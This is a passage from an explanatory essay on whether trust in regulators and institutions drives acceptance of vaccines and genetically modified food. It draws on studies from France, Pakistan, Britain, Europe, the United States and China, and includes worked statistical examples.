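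Much else changed in those months. *The role of professional socialisation in confidence in vaccines and vaccination decision-makers* reports that the share of French adults who had been vaccinated or were willing to be rose from about 45 percent in December 2020 to 80 percent in July 2021. That month the government announced a health pass, which gave people a practical reason to get vaccinated and opponents of the vaccine a new grievance.

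The order of events is clearer in other studies in the review by Conway-Moore and colleagues. In one, researchers asked 492 Americans early in the pandemic, well before a vaccine existed, which sources of information they trusted, and checked 15 months later whether they had been vaccinated. After adjustment for income, education and similar differences, people who trusted their state health department had 2.4 times the odds of vaccination, while those who trusted the White House, then occupied by Donald Trump, had 0.42 times the odds. For trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal agency that recommends vaccines but does not license them, the odds ratio was 1.76, but the interval around that estimate included no effect.

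A British study of 633 adults also found that it matters which institution people trust. People with low confidence in the National Health Service had 7.5 times the odds of refusing the vaccine, though this estimate is very imprecise (interval 2 to 27). Low confidence in the central government made no visible difference.

Trust may also influence what people intend more than what they do. Among 6,379 people in nine countries, trust in scientists was linked about four times as strongly to the intention to be vaccinated as to vaccination seven months later. The link with vaccination was barely distinguishable from zero. Perhaps many people who distrusted scientists were vaccinated anyway, to travel or keep a job.

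### The fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan

None of these studies could control who lost trust. A natural experiment comes closer, because an event outside the researcher's control changes trust for some people and not others, and comparing the two groups shows the effect of that change.

In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the city, hoping to obtain DNA from the children in the compound. The health workers he hired did not know the campaign's real purpose, and the Pakistani health authorities had not agreed to it. The Guardian revealed the scheme in July 2011. The Pakistani Taliban, who had long campaigned against vaccines, used the news to accuse health workers of spying for the CIA and to claim that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise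 Muslims.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) estimated what happened to vaccination afterwards using difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. The researchers expected the news and the propaganda to have the most influence in districts where many people supported Islamist parties, several of which had close ties to the Taliban. The figures in this table are invented to show the calculation.

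| Districts | Vaccinated, children born before the news | Vaccinated, children born after the news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low support for Islamist parties | 50% | 51% | +1 point |
| High support for Islamist parties | 40% | 30% | −10 points |

Comparing the districts only after the news would suggest an effect of 21 points, but 10 points of that gap already existed. Looking only at the change in the high-support districts would suggest a fall of 10 points, but vaccination elsewhere rose by one point over the same period, and the high-support districts would presumably have shared in the rise. Subtracting one change from the other deals with both problems:

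−10 − (+1) = −11 points.

The answer is right only if vaccination would have changed by the same amount in both kinds of district without the news, which nobody can observe. But if vaccination rates had already been diverging for other reasons, the divergence should appear among children born before the news. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann checked month by month and found no such trend.

The analysis used vaccination records for 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012, and counted a child as vaccinated only if an interviewer had seen the vaccination recorded on the child's card. Most Pakistani children who receive the polio vaccine have their first dose within three months of birth, so children born after July 2011 reached that age after the news, while most parents of children born before March 2011 had already decided whether to vaccinate. The main comparison excluded children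 born between those dates.

Instead of sorting districts into two groups, they used the share of the vote that a coalition of Islamist parties had won in 2008. Their equation was, in simplified form,

vaccinated = β × (born after the news × Islamist support) + district effect + birth-month effect + other factors.

The district effect removes lasting differences between districts, and the birth-month effect removes changes that affected the whole country. β is then the difference-in-differences, expressed as the change in vaccination per standard deviation of Islamist support. The next table gives the estimates for the first dose of each vaccine; DPT protects against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus.

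| Vaccine | Average share vaccinated | Fall per standard deviation of Islamist support | Fall as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 points | 14% |
| DPT | 45.3% | 5.4 points | 12% |
| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 points | 19% |

The last column shows why the working paper's abstract reports a decline of 12 to 20 percent, while the journal version by Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), which has the same title, reports 23 to 39 percent. The smaller figures are for a difference of one standard deviation in Islamist support. The larger ones compare districts at the 90th and 10th percentiles, which are about two standard deviations apart, so the percentages roughly double. The working paper already gives both sets of figures, so the effect did not grow between the two versions.

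These percentages are relative, so a 14 percent fall in polio vaccination means 5.8 fewer children vaccinated in every hundred. They also describe how much further vaccination fell in some districts than in others. If parents all over Pakistan had lost confidence equally, the birth-month effect would have absorbed the loss and the estimate would have been zero.

### What changed in Pakistan besides trust

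The evidence suggests that vaccination fell because of parents' decisions rather than because vaccinators stayed away from dangerous districts. According to official records, the number of vaccination drives changed no differently in high-support districts than in low-support ones, and attacks on vaccinators began only in July 2012, as the study period ended. In high-support districts, parents of sick children also became less likely to consult a doctor, and families relied more on traditional birth attendants. Polio and DPT vaccination fell by about three points more for girls than for boys, which fits the sterilisation rumour because it concerned girls in particular.

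The risk of the vaccines had not changed. As far as Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann know, even the doses in the fake campaign were safe. So people clearly gave up a beneficial product for reasons unrelated to any new danger from it, and children were probably harmed as a result. Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district per year, roughly double the average, although that estimate rests on only four years of data.

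The evidence that trust was the reason is weaker. The household survey recorded vaccinations and visits to doctors, not trust, so Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann had to infer the loss of trust from what parents did. The Taliban also attacked more than the honesty of health workers: they told parents that the vaccine would harm their daughters. A mother who believed this had a reason to refuse even if she thought the nurse was honest.

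The propaganda may have mattered more than the news. Vaccination fell most where many people did not follow newspapers and television, and where more people both relied on religious leaders for news and supported the Taliban. Newspapers and television had covered the CIA's scheme widely, so if the revelation alone had put parents off, vaccination should have fallen most where people followed them. The data on media habits come from 2013, after the events, so this evidence is only suggestive. The propaganda also gained much of its force because one of its wilder-sounding accusations, that vaccinators worked for the CIA, had turned out to be partly true.

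Pakistan's medicines regulator was not involved. The episode damaged the credibility of door-to-door health workers and of a foreign intelligence agency, which had little credibility to begin with. The French results also don't concern a regulator, only the government and scientists. Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that trust only reflects what people already like, at least for vaccination. They don't show that trust in a regulator also affects acceptance, and the British surveys on genetically modified food, which did ask about regulation, suggest that it doesn't.

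One reason for the difference may be that people have to decide about vaccination on a particular day, often with a health worker waiting for the answer. An opinion about genetically modified food requires no such decision and may rest on older convictions about nature and technology. Trust could plausibly affect whether someone accepts a vaccine without changing what they think of genetically modified food.

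### An experiment that could settle the question

To settle the question, a study would have to change people's trust in a regulator without changing anything else they believe about the product. Existing experiments come close to this but don't quite achieve it. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) randomly varied whether 328 British adults saw the government admit uncertainty about Covid-19 vaccines, then measured their trust and their intention to be vaccinated. But an admission of uncertainty also gives people information about the vaccine. In *How Does the Vaccine Approval Procedure Affect Covid-19 Vaccination Intentions?*, Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues (2022) studied the approval process, which is the regulator's own work. However, a stricter procedure could make people think better of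 the vaccine as well as the regulator.

A cleaner study would use a food that has been on sale for years and give all participants the same account of its safety record. The researchers would first measure how much participants like the technology and trust the agency. They would then tell a random third of them something true and reassuring about the agency alone, for example that its inspectors are barred from working in the industry for five years after they leave.

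Another third would receive something unrelated to the agency that makes them like the food more, perhaps a tasting. In a Nordic experiment that Scholderer analysed, 746 people tried cheeses, and three weeks later some of them received their favourite again, labelled as coming from a genetically modified culture. The last third would get neither treatment. Some months later, the researchers would ask everyone again about trust, perceived risk and acceptance, and record what they bought.

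The causal-chain account would be right if the news about the agency lowered perceived risk and increased purchases, while the tasting did not change trust in the agency. The associationist account would be right if the tasting raised trust in the agency but the news did not increase purchases. If both treatments worked, Kelley's feedback would be real, and the useful result would be the relative size of the two effects.

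Such a study would need to be large. Suppose that the news raised trust by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of trust lowered perceived risk by 0.16, the size of the association that Pauer and colleagues found across 33 hazards. Perceived risk would then fall by 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each group would need about

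2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.048² ≈ 6,800 people,

or somewhat fewer if the analysis made use of the answers people gave at the start. An experiment with a few hundred participants could easily miss a real effect of this size.

Real events could supplement the experiment. The change of American president reversed which party was more sceptical of the government's ability to regulate AI, but it also changed the policies people were judging. Researchers could learn more if a regulator introduced a visible reform, such as publishing every inspection report, in some randomly chosen regions a year before the others. They could then compare what people in the two sets of regions bought, used or voted for during that year.

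## Genetically modified food: similar evidence, different publics

Genetically modified (GM) food is a useful test of the claim because an approved crop carries much the same risk wherever people eat it, but acceptance differs widely between countries. Scientists make these crops by altering a plant's genes, for example to make it resist an insect. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food. In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (2004), Gaskell, Allum and colleagues likewise wrote that scientific assessment pointed to no unique risks. Environmental risks vary more from place to place because they depend on local weeds, insects and farming.

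EU countries have made opposite decisions about MON810, an insect-resistant maize. The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the whole EU, judged it safe for health and the environment, but a 2015 directive lets member states forbid its cultivation. Spain continued to grow it, but *Why rational argument fails the genetic modification (GM) debate* (Mallinson, Russell et al., 2018) reports that around 20 countries had opted out by 2017, counting Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland separately.

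### Europe and the United States

*Worlds apart?* (Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues, 1999) is the best-known comparison of European and American attitudes to GM food. It used surveys from 1996 and 1997, with about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries. Europeans trusted regulatory procedures less than Americans did and were more likely to see GM crops as a threat to the environment and the moral order, according to The Irish Times' *Americans are 'more positive' about GM foods than Europeans*. Americans knew less textbook science but were much more supportive of GM food and their regulators. European distrust predated the newspapers' "Frankenstein foods" headlines, so the headlines can't have created it.

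That fits the claim, but Americans were less happy than Europeans about genetic testing and about transplanting animal organs into people. The Food and Drug Administration oversees both such transplants and much of the American food supply. If trust in the regulator made Americans relaxed about GM food, it should have made them relaxed about transplants too.

A later survey by the economist Jayson Lusk, described in FoodNavigator's *US takes the biscuit* (2003), found that French and English consumers trusted their food agencies' information about GM food much less than Americans did. They also worried more about the environment in general and expected less of technology. Any of these differences could explain why they liked GM food less. Differences in knowledge probably don't explain it, since consumers in all three countries scored similarly on true-or-false questions, although the French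 strongly believed that they were well informed.

The gap in opinion is smaller than is commonly thought. In Gallup polls, 40 percent of Britons, 45 percent of Americans and 47 percent of Canadians favoured biotechnology in food and farming. American confidence in the regulator was not especially high either. *Surveys show similar views among Americans and Europeans toward genetically modified foods*, published by The Non-GMO Report, which takes a side in the dispute, cites a Rutgers survey in which 63 percent of Americans said the government lacked the tools to regulate GM food. In a later Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, conducted in 2019 and 2020, 38 percent of Americans called GM food unsafe to eat and 27 percent called it safe. The medians across the 20 countries were 48 and 13 percent.

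The difference in what farmers grow is far larger. The United States has about 1.4 times as much cropland as the EU but devotes almost 600 times as much land to GM crops, according to *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods* in The New Atlantis. By the end of 1999, about 60 percent of the food in American shops came from biotechnology products, and there was little sign of a broad consumer backlash, Just Food reported in its summary of a paper by the political scientists Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel.

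Americans may have accepted genetically modified (GM) food mostly without noticing it. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group on risk perception, argues that ordinary Americans have no opinions about GM food and just eat it in huge quantities, so surveys asking whether they fear it are not valid. On that view, American acceptance consists largely of eating the food, and is little evidence of what people think of the technology or its regulators.

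### The moratorium

The EU approved no new GM crops or foods between 1998 and 2004, although no law imposed this moratorium. A group of national governments blocked approvals, and five of the 15 member states still opposed new rules that would have allowed approvals to resume, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*. The magazine quotes Joschka Fischer, then Germany's foreign minister, on what Europeans thought of GM food: "It does not matter what research shows; they just do not want it."

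Many of Fischer's voters disagreed with him. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, which compiles two decades of surveys, shows that 42 percent of Germans with an opinion supported GM food in 1999 and 40 percent in 2002. *Seeds, food and trade wars*, a comparison of American and European polls, says the claim that public opinion directly caused the transatlantic trade dispute over the moratorium is tenuous. It suggests that interest groups on both sides were fanning the dispute.

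In *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, Lynch and Vogel pointed to the size of the industry. In the late 1990s the United States had about 1,300 biotechnology companies with 153,000 employees, while the EU had 485 with 39,000, so European politicians had less to lose by refusing to approve genetically modified products. Lynch and Vogel put more weight on a wider change in how European politics dealt with risk. The moratorium was a policy decision, so it is poor evidence of what the public trusted or would have eaten.

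### Trust rose while support fell

Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, tracked both trust and support for over a decade. From 1999 it asked whether "our government in making regulations on biotechnology" was doing a good job for society, which is close to asking whether people trust the regulator. The trust surplus is the percentage who said yes minus the percentage who said no, leaving out those who didn't know. Support means agreeing that GM food should be encouraged. The support column below is a simple average of the 15 countries that were EU members throughout.

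| Year | Average support for GM food | Trust surplus of the national government |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 50% | not asked |
| 1999 | 39% | 22 |
| 2002 | 42% | 27 |
| 2005 | 32% | 33 |
| 2010 | 28% | 46 |

A surplus of 22 means that 61 percent approved of the government's work and 39 percent did not. By 2010 the split was 73 to 27. If the claim were correct, support for GM food should have risen too, but it had fallen by 11 points.

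The comparison has limits, because the trust question covered all biotechnology and some people may have been thinking of medicines. The EU also admitted 12 new members during the period, which could have affected the trust figures. But the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* reached a similar conclusion about another regulator. Confidence in the EU's regulation of biotechnology had increased, with no evidence that this influenced what people intended to buy, especially for GM food.

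Britain fits the claim better. James and Marks tracked combined confidence in industry, universities and government there, which fell between 1996 and 1999 and had recovered by 2002. Support for GM food moved the same way, falling from 52 to 37 percent and then rising to 46. But confidence ended ten points higher than it started, while support ended six points lower.

Across 32 countries in the 2010 survey, trust in the government on biotechnology barely correlated with support for GM food (0.01, or about 0.1 without Cyprus, an extreme case). In Cyprus, 93 percent of people with an opinion thought the government was doing a good job of regulating biotechnology, and 10 percent supported GM food. In Britain the figures were 67 and 44 percent.

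Government policy predicted support better than trust in regulation did. Support averaged 33 percent in the six countries where farmers grew GM crops and 20 percent in the six with formal bans. Trust in the government's regulation was nearly the same in both groups, at 79 and 75 percent. Governments may have been following public opinion, or people may have drawn their own conclusions from seeing a crop banned or grown nearby.

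### Two kinds of apple

In the same survey, interviewers described two ways of making apple trees resist disease, both of which would let growers use less pesticide. The first adds a gene from another species, such as a bacterium, and the second adds one from a wild apple. This table compares the answers with those for GM food in general, again among people with an opinion.

| | GM food | Apple with a gene from another species | Apple with a wild apple's gene |
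|---|---|---|---|
| Think it safe | 27% | 37% | 53% |
| Think it unnatural | 76% | 78% | 57% |
| Support it | 27% | 33% | 55% |

Support was twice as high in the last column as in the first, though the regulator was the same. Trust in the regulator can't easily explain the difference, unless people trust the same officials with one technique and not with another.

The European Commission's report stresses the benefit to consumers, an explanation found throughout the series. Mongabay's *Europeans, Biofuels and Biotechnology* (2006) summed up the previous round by warning that people would stay sceptical unless new products had benefits they could see. But benefit appears to have mattered less than the source of the gene. Support was six points higher for the first apple, which needs less pesticide, than for GM food in general. It was another 22 points higher for the second apple, which has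 the same benefit and differs only in where the gene comes from. The questions about the two apples were worded slightly differently, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Europeans were also far more favourable to biotechnology in medicine than in food. In 2010, 64 percent approved of gene therapy and 63 percent of embryonic stem cell research, though most of those who approved did so only if strict laws regulated the work. People clearly care about regulation here, but they may require it before they consider any technology. If so, it would not explain why they accept one product and refuse another.

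A general European distrust of regulators doesn't fit the evidence either. The news service Science|Business reported in *Public not to blame for tech gap with US* that Europeans had more confidence than Americans and Canadians in the regulation of nanotechnology. It also reported that the two groups had a fairly similar outlook on new technologies, with GM crops the one clear exception apart from nuclear energy.

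EU law has since moved towards the distinction people drew between the apples. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the existing GM rules covered gene-edited plants, which have changes to their own genes but need not contain genes from elsewhere. In December 2025 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to exempt many of these plants from most of the rules, if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. They left formal adoption for 2026. The deal would require labels on seed but not on food in shops. Plants with genes from unrelated species would stay under the existing rules.

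### Pure food

A study by Mallinson and colleagues helps explain why the source of a gene matters so much. They surveyed 3,116 adults aged 18 to 65 across the United Kingdom in early 2016. Their measure of acceptance combined willingness to eat GM food with attitudes to growing and selling it. They ran two regressions, which estimate how strongly each factor is associated with acceptance when the other factors in the model are held constant. One covered people's general outlook and the other their attitudes to GM food. A coefficient of 0.15 means that people who are one standard deviation higher on a factor are 0.15 standard deviations more accepting.

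| Factor | Coefficient | Share of differences in acceptance it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **General outlook** | | |
| Belief in the sanctity of food | −0.39 | 18.8% |
| Belief in investing in science | 0.18 | 10.6% |
| Dislike of unfamiliar food | −0.16 | 3.4% |
| **Attitudes to GM food** | | |
| Emotional dislike | −0.38 | 54.2% |
| Benefits judged greater than risks | 0.35 | 9.9% |
| Trust in government and multinationals | 0.15 | 2.5% |
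| Belief that it can be eco-friendly | 0.11 | 0.6% |

The result for the sanctity of food is the more informative of the two large ones because its questions never mentioned genetic modification. They covered avoiding processed food, additives and pesticides, and supporting organic food. Someone who checks labels to avoid additives is likely to refuse GM food too, whatever they think of the agency that approved it.

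Emotional dislike is a less impressive predictor than its 54.2 percent suggests, because people who scored high on it had more or less rejected GM food already. They scored high if they agreed, for instance, that the food is alien or could harm future generations.

Trust appears to be a minor influence. But the measure combines trust in the integrity of government and multinational companies when they give information about GM food, so a respondent who trusts the British government but not Monsanto has no good way to answer. Trust in universities, doctors and campaign groups, which the researchers also grouped together, made no detectable difference.

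The 2.5 percent is also trust's contribution after the model controls for dislike. If distrust of the authorities is one reason people dislike GM food, the model attributes that effect to dislike. Poortinga and Pidgeon's British data left the same possibility open.

A national average can also hide opposite patterns. Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* examined opinion around GM Nation?, the British government's public consultation of 2002 and 2003. Among better-off people, scepticism about the authorities undermined trust in them. Among working-class and less educated people, the more sceptical tended to be more trusting, perhaps because they saw questioning officials as a normal part of relying on them.

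### China

China looks like a clear counterexample. In the 2018 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey by a public relations firm, 84 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted their government, though some may have been reluctant to say otherwise. That same year, Cui and Shoemaker published *Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food*, a consumer survey covering every Chinese province. Only 11.9 percent of respondents had a positive view of GM food, while 46.7 percent had a negative one. Nearly 14 percent thought the technology was a form of bioterrorism aimed at China.

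But although China's agriculture ministry and its scientists generally favoured GM food, Cui and Shoemaker found that 11.7 percent of respondents trusted the government on the subject and 23.2 percent trusted scientists. So people who trust their government in general may not believe what it says about GM food.

With the narrower measure, trust and acceptance are both low in China, which is now consistent with the claim. This doesn't confirm that low trust causes low acceptance, because a shopper who already thinks GM soya is a foreign plot will distrust a ministry that recommends it.

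Public hostility did not determine policy on GM crops. At the end of 2023 the Chinese government licensed domestic companies to produce and sell GM maize and soybean seed. European governments with less hostile publics had spent years blocking such crops.

### Scandal, campaigns and labels

Europe may have differed from America over GM food because of an accident of timing. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, just as the first GM crops were reaching the market. Gaskell and colleagues thought that such food scares had made Europeans alert to the dangers of industrial farming and to weak oversight of it. *More than a Food Fight*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, links the loss of trust on the continent to the disease's arrival there.

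The dates don't fit this explanation well. In the Eurobarometer survey of autumn 1996, months after the British announcement, half of those with an opinion still supported GM food. Most of the decline came later. By 2010 the European Commission's researchers considered the crisis of confidence in regulators to be over, yet support was at its lowest. If a scandal had reduced support only by lowering trust, support should have recovered when trust did. The scandal may instead have had effects that no longer depended on trust, for instance by prompting supermarkets and governments to take positions they then kept.

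Food culture can help explain why Austrian support for GM food stayed low, between 22 and 33 percent, but cultures rarely change fast enough to explain why Greek support fell from 49 percent to 10 percent in 14 years.

Campaigns could work that quickly, and the industry was vulnerable to them. In *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us about the Adoption*, a case study meant to offer lessons for later food inventions, Mohorčich (2018) found that the companies' reputation for secrecy and aggression had harmed their cause. The firms saw their work as humanitarian and good for the environment, and the opposition largely took them by surprise. Simple press bias is less likely to explain the public's opposition, because Gaskell and colleagues found that European coverage was generally positive even while the public was turning against the technology. They suspected that people were reacting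 to the sheer number of stories about a controversial subject.

Labels might matter because people can only refuse what they can identify. The EU required them early, whereas most American shoppers had no labels to check until the 2020s. But labels don't necessarily put people off. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) found that when Vermont briefly made labels compulsory in 2016, opposition there fell by 19 percent relative to the rest of the country. Labelling may have made the food seem less like something the industry was hiding.

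### The share that trust can explain

In 2010, trust in the government's regulation of biotechnology explained almost none of the variation between 32 European countries in their support for genetically modified food. With so few countries, chance could hide a true correlation of up to about 0.35. Trust would then explain about 12 percent of the variation (0.35 squared), which is a reasonable upper limit.

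The gap between Europe and the United States allows only a rougher estimate. Suppose that Americans trust their regulators a full standard deviation more than Europeans do, which would be a large difference, and that Mallinson and colleagues' coefficient of 0.15 measures a real effect of trust. American acceptance would then be 0.15 standard deviations higher. If acceptance follows a bell curve, that moves at most

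0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06,

or six people in every hundred, from opposing GM food to supporting it. If trust also works by reducing dislike, the true effect might be twice as large.

Six points would account for all of the five-point difference between Britain and the United States in Gallup's polls, but less than a fifth of the 34-point difference between Britain and Greece in 2010. Trust doesn't explain the difference with Greece anyway, because the Greeks trusted their government's regulation more than the British trusted theirs.

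## Vaccines: nearly the same risk, different confidence across countries

Childhood vaccines are a cleaner test than GM food, because families in almost every country use them and the products are much the same. A measles vaccine carries the same small risk of fever or a rash in Buenos Aires as in Paris. Where products differ, the countries with more confidence in vaccines don't always use the one with fewer side effects. Many poorer countries still give infants an older whooping-cough vaccine that causes more fevers than the one France and Japan use.

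Confidence in vaccines varies widely between countries, even though the risk is nearly the same. De Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* that 89.4 percent of people in Argentina strongly agreed in late 2015 that vaccines are safe, compared with 8.9 percent in both Japan and France.

Vaccine confidence is the share of people who agree or strongly agree that vaccines are safe, effective or important. It measures what people think of vaccines. A mother can be sure the measles vaccine is safe without knowing that her country has a medicines regulator, so evidence about trust in regulators has to come from other questions.

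### How far to believe the map

The estimates combine 290 surveys of 284,381 adults in 149 countries between September 2015 and December 2019. Respondents were asked separately whether they agreed that vaccines are safe, effective, and important for children to have. Some surveys offered more answers than others between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", so De Figueiredo and colleagues kept the two extreme answers and merged everything in between.

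Pollsters had surveyed 67 of the countries only once, so the researchers used a statistical model (a multinomial logit Gaussian process) to fill the gaps. It treats the three shares in each country, which must add up to 100 percent, as curves that change gradually over time. The estimates stay close to the data around the date of a survey and become less certain further away. The interval for Argentina's 89.4 percent is 88 to 91, while the interval for Liberia's 86.1 percent is 67 to 98. When the researchers withheld some of the data, the model's predictions of it were off by about ten points on average. Errors of that size make the exact ranking of countries doubtful, but they can't account for a gap of 80 points.

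Response styles are a more serious problem. People in some countries readily choose the strongest answer, while people in others avoid it, whatever the subject. Suppose 85 percent of people in each of two countries agree that vaccines are safe. If three quarters of those who agree in the first country do so "strongly", but only one quarter in the second, the map will show 64 percent for the first and 21 percent for the second. Differences in translation, or between face-to-face interviews and online forms, can have the same effect. Merging the middle answers makes this worse, because the result depends entirely on who picks the extremes. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs validation and may hide important differences among people with milder views.

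Response styles can't be the whole explanation, though. People who avoid strong answers should avoid them for all three statements, but the French and Japanese, whose doubts were mainly about safety, did not. Turkey, Morocco and Georgia had the lowest shares of people who strongly agreed that vaccines are important. Turkey's share was 22.1 percent, so the shares in France and Japan were at least that high.

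Surveys that count milder agreement also find France unusually sceptical, but by a smaller margin. D'Silva, Fullerton and colleagues (2024), in *A global survey to understand general vaccine trust*, questioned 1,000 people in each of seven countries in August 2023. Trust in COVID-19 vaccines was highest in Brazil, at 84.6 percent, and lowest in France, at 55 percent. Karafillakis (2026), in *Vaccine confidence trends in 2026*, reports that 64 percent of Europeans agree that vaccines are safe, a significantly smaller share than in any other region. The true differences between countries are probably large, but smaller than the figures for Argentina and France suggest.

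### Trust and COVID-19 vaccination in Europe

Europe's COVID-19 campaign is an even closer comparison, because the European Commission helped buy the vaccines for the whole EU and the European Medicines Agency assessed them for every member state. Yet vaccination rates across the continent ranged from 25 to 98 percent.

Bergmann, Bethmann and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of national context on COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy across Europe*, tried to explain the differences using interviews with 45,929 people aged 50 and over in 26 EU countries. They counted people as accepting the vaccine if they had received a dose by summer 2021 or intended to get one. Their figures on trust came from a different survey, Eurobarometer's *Attitudes on vaccination against Covid-19* (2021), which asked people to choose the sources they would trust more for reliable information. About 49 percent of those over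 50 named the health authorities and 19 percent the national government. The 19 percent may leave out people who trust their government but trust their doctor more.

The table shows how strongly each national average correlated with the share of people who accepted the vaccine. Bergmann and colleagues recalculated some of the correlations without Bulgaria and Romania, where acceptance was by far the lowest.

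| National measure | Correlation, all 26 countries | Without Bulgaria and Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the vaccines are effective | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Belief that the vaccines are safe | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Low perceived corruption | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Trust in health authorities | 0.47 | not given |
| Trust in national government | 0.23 | not given |
| Life expectancy | 0.81 | not given |

Trust in the government could account for about 5 percent of the differences between countries (0.23 squared), and trust in the health authorities for about 22 percent. Belief in the vaccine's safety could account for only slightly more, at 27 percent. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 26 countries. For trust in government, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.6.

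Life expectancy predicts vaccination rates better than any of the other measures, even though it isn't an opinion about vaccines. Countries where people live longer tend to be richer and to have better hospitals and more schooling, any of which might help a vaccination campaign.

### How two countries can hide a pattern

Comparing the 0.71 for safety with the 0.23 for trust in government would be unfair, because the first figure excludes two outlying countries that the second includes. An example with eight invented countries shows how much this can matter.

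| Country | Trust the health authorities | Accept the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 78% |
| B | 40% | 80% |
| C | 50% | 82% |
| D | 50% | 88% |
| E | 60% | 90% |
| F | 70% | 92% |
| G | 50% | 42% |
| H | 50% | 48% |

To calculate a correlation, one first works out how far each country is from the average on both measures. Multiplying the two distances for each country and adding up the results gives the top of the fraction. The bottom is the square root of the summed squared distances for trust times those for acceptance. For countries A to F this comes to

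380 ÷ √(1,000 × 166) = 0.93,

which is nearly a perfect straight line. With G and H included, it becomes

380 ÷ √(1,000 × 2,584) = 0.24.

G and H have average trust, so they don't change the numerator, but their very low acceptance makes the denominator much larger. In both calculations, ten extra points of trust go with 3.8 extra points of acceptance. Some other problem lowers acceptance in G and H, which makes this pattern harder to see.

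Leaving out Bulgaria and Romania would probably raise the correlations for trust, as it did for safety, because the two countries were not among those with the lowest trust (Bergmann, Bethmann and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Outliers can also strengthen a pattern. Including the two countries raises the correlation for corruption from 0.36 to 0.52, because people see both as corrupt, as the pattern would predict.

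A theory of vaccine refusal ought to explain Bulgarians and Romanians in particular, so dropping their countries because they don't fit doesn't solve the problem. It is more sensible to give the figures for every measure both with and without them.

### Countries are not people

Bergmann and colleagues then built a multilevel model, which separates differences between countries from differences between people within them. About 26 percent of the variation in acceptance lay between countries. Respondents' age, health, income and other personal characteristics explained only 3.5 percent of this between-country variation. Adding the national measures, grouped into four indices, raised the share explained to 78 percent.

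An index combining trust in the government, trust in the health authorities and low corruption had no significant effect on whether people accepted the vaccine, and the estimate was slightly negative. The index of belief in the vaccine's safety and effectiveness was associated with a 2.1-point rise in the chance of acceptance.

Bergmann and colleagues conclude that governments should rely less on the credibility of institutions and more on clear information about the vaccine. That goes further than the result allows, because belief in the vaccine may itself depend on trust, just as dislike of GM food may. It is also unsurprising that people who think a vaccine is safe and effective are willing to have it.

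A result about countries also does not show what is true of individuals. Assuming it does is called the ecological fallacy. In this invented example, two countries have equal populations.

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust the health authorities | 80% | 40% |
| Vaccinated among those who trust them | 90% | 60% |
| Vaccinated among those who don't | 90% | 60% |

Higher vaccination in a country with more trust doesn't show that trust makes people accept the vaccine. Country X could have more of both than country Y even if, within each country, trusting people were no more likely to be vaccinated than their distrustful neighbours. For example, X might send nurses to every workplace while Y expects people to drive to a hospital.

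Surveying individuals doesn't remove the problem if the researcher pools the countries. A sample of 100 people from each country contains 120 trusting people and 80 distrustful ones. Of the trusting people, 72 + 24 = 96 are vaccinated, or 80 percent. Of the distrustful people, 18 + 36 = 54 are vaccinated, or 67.5 percent. The pooled data therefore show a gap of 12.5 points, even though trusting and distrustful people within each country are vaccinated at the same rate.

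A person's own trust may still matter, despite the weak correlation for trust in European governments. In the French panel, undecided people who came to trust the government were more likely to get vaccinated. Researchers in the Japanese prefecture of Fukuoka asked mothers how much they trusted the government's handling of vaccination, which is closer to trust in a regulator than what most surveys measure. According to *How populist-aligned views affect receipt of non-COVID-19-related public health interventions*, mothers who trusted it had 2.4 times the odds of having a daughter vaccinated against human papillomavirus, after adjustment for other differences. Confidence can therefore be very low in Japan as a whole while vaccination still varies with trust among Japanese families. However, the mothers answered after deciding about the vaccine, so some may have adjusted their trust to fit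 their decision.

People's confidence in vaccines may depend on both their own trust in science and the trust of those around them. In *Trust in science, social consensus, and vaccine confidence*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and Jackson (2021) analysed survey answers on trust in science and scientists, and on attitudes to vaccines, collected in 2018 from more than 120,000 people in 126 countries. They found that people were more confident about vaccination in countries where trust in science was high, even when their own trust was the same.

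Sturgis and colleagues also found that personal trust in science was more closely linked to vaccine confidence in countries where people broadly agreed that science is trustworthy. One possible reason is that trusting scientists in those countries also means accepting what they say about vaccines, while in countries where opinion is divided, someone may trust scientists in general but have heard from a relative or a politician that vaccines are an exception. But the data come from a single survey, and countries that trust science may have other things in common, such as good clinics, that raise confidence in vaccines.

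### Doubtful parents, vaccinated children

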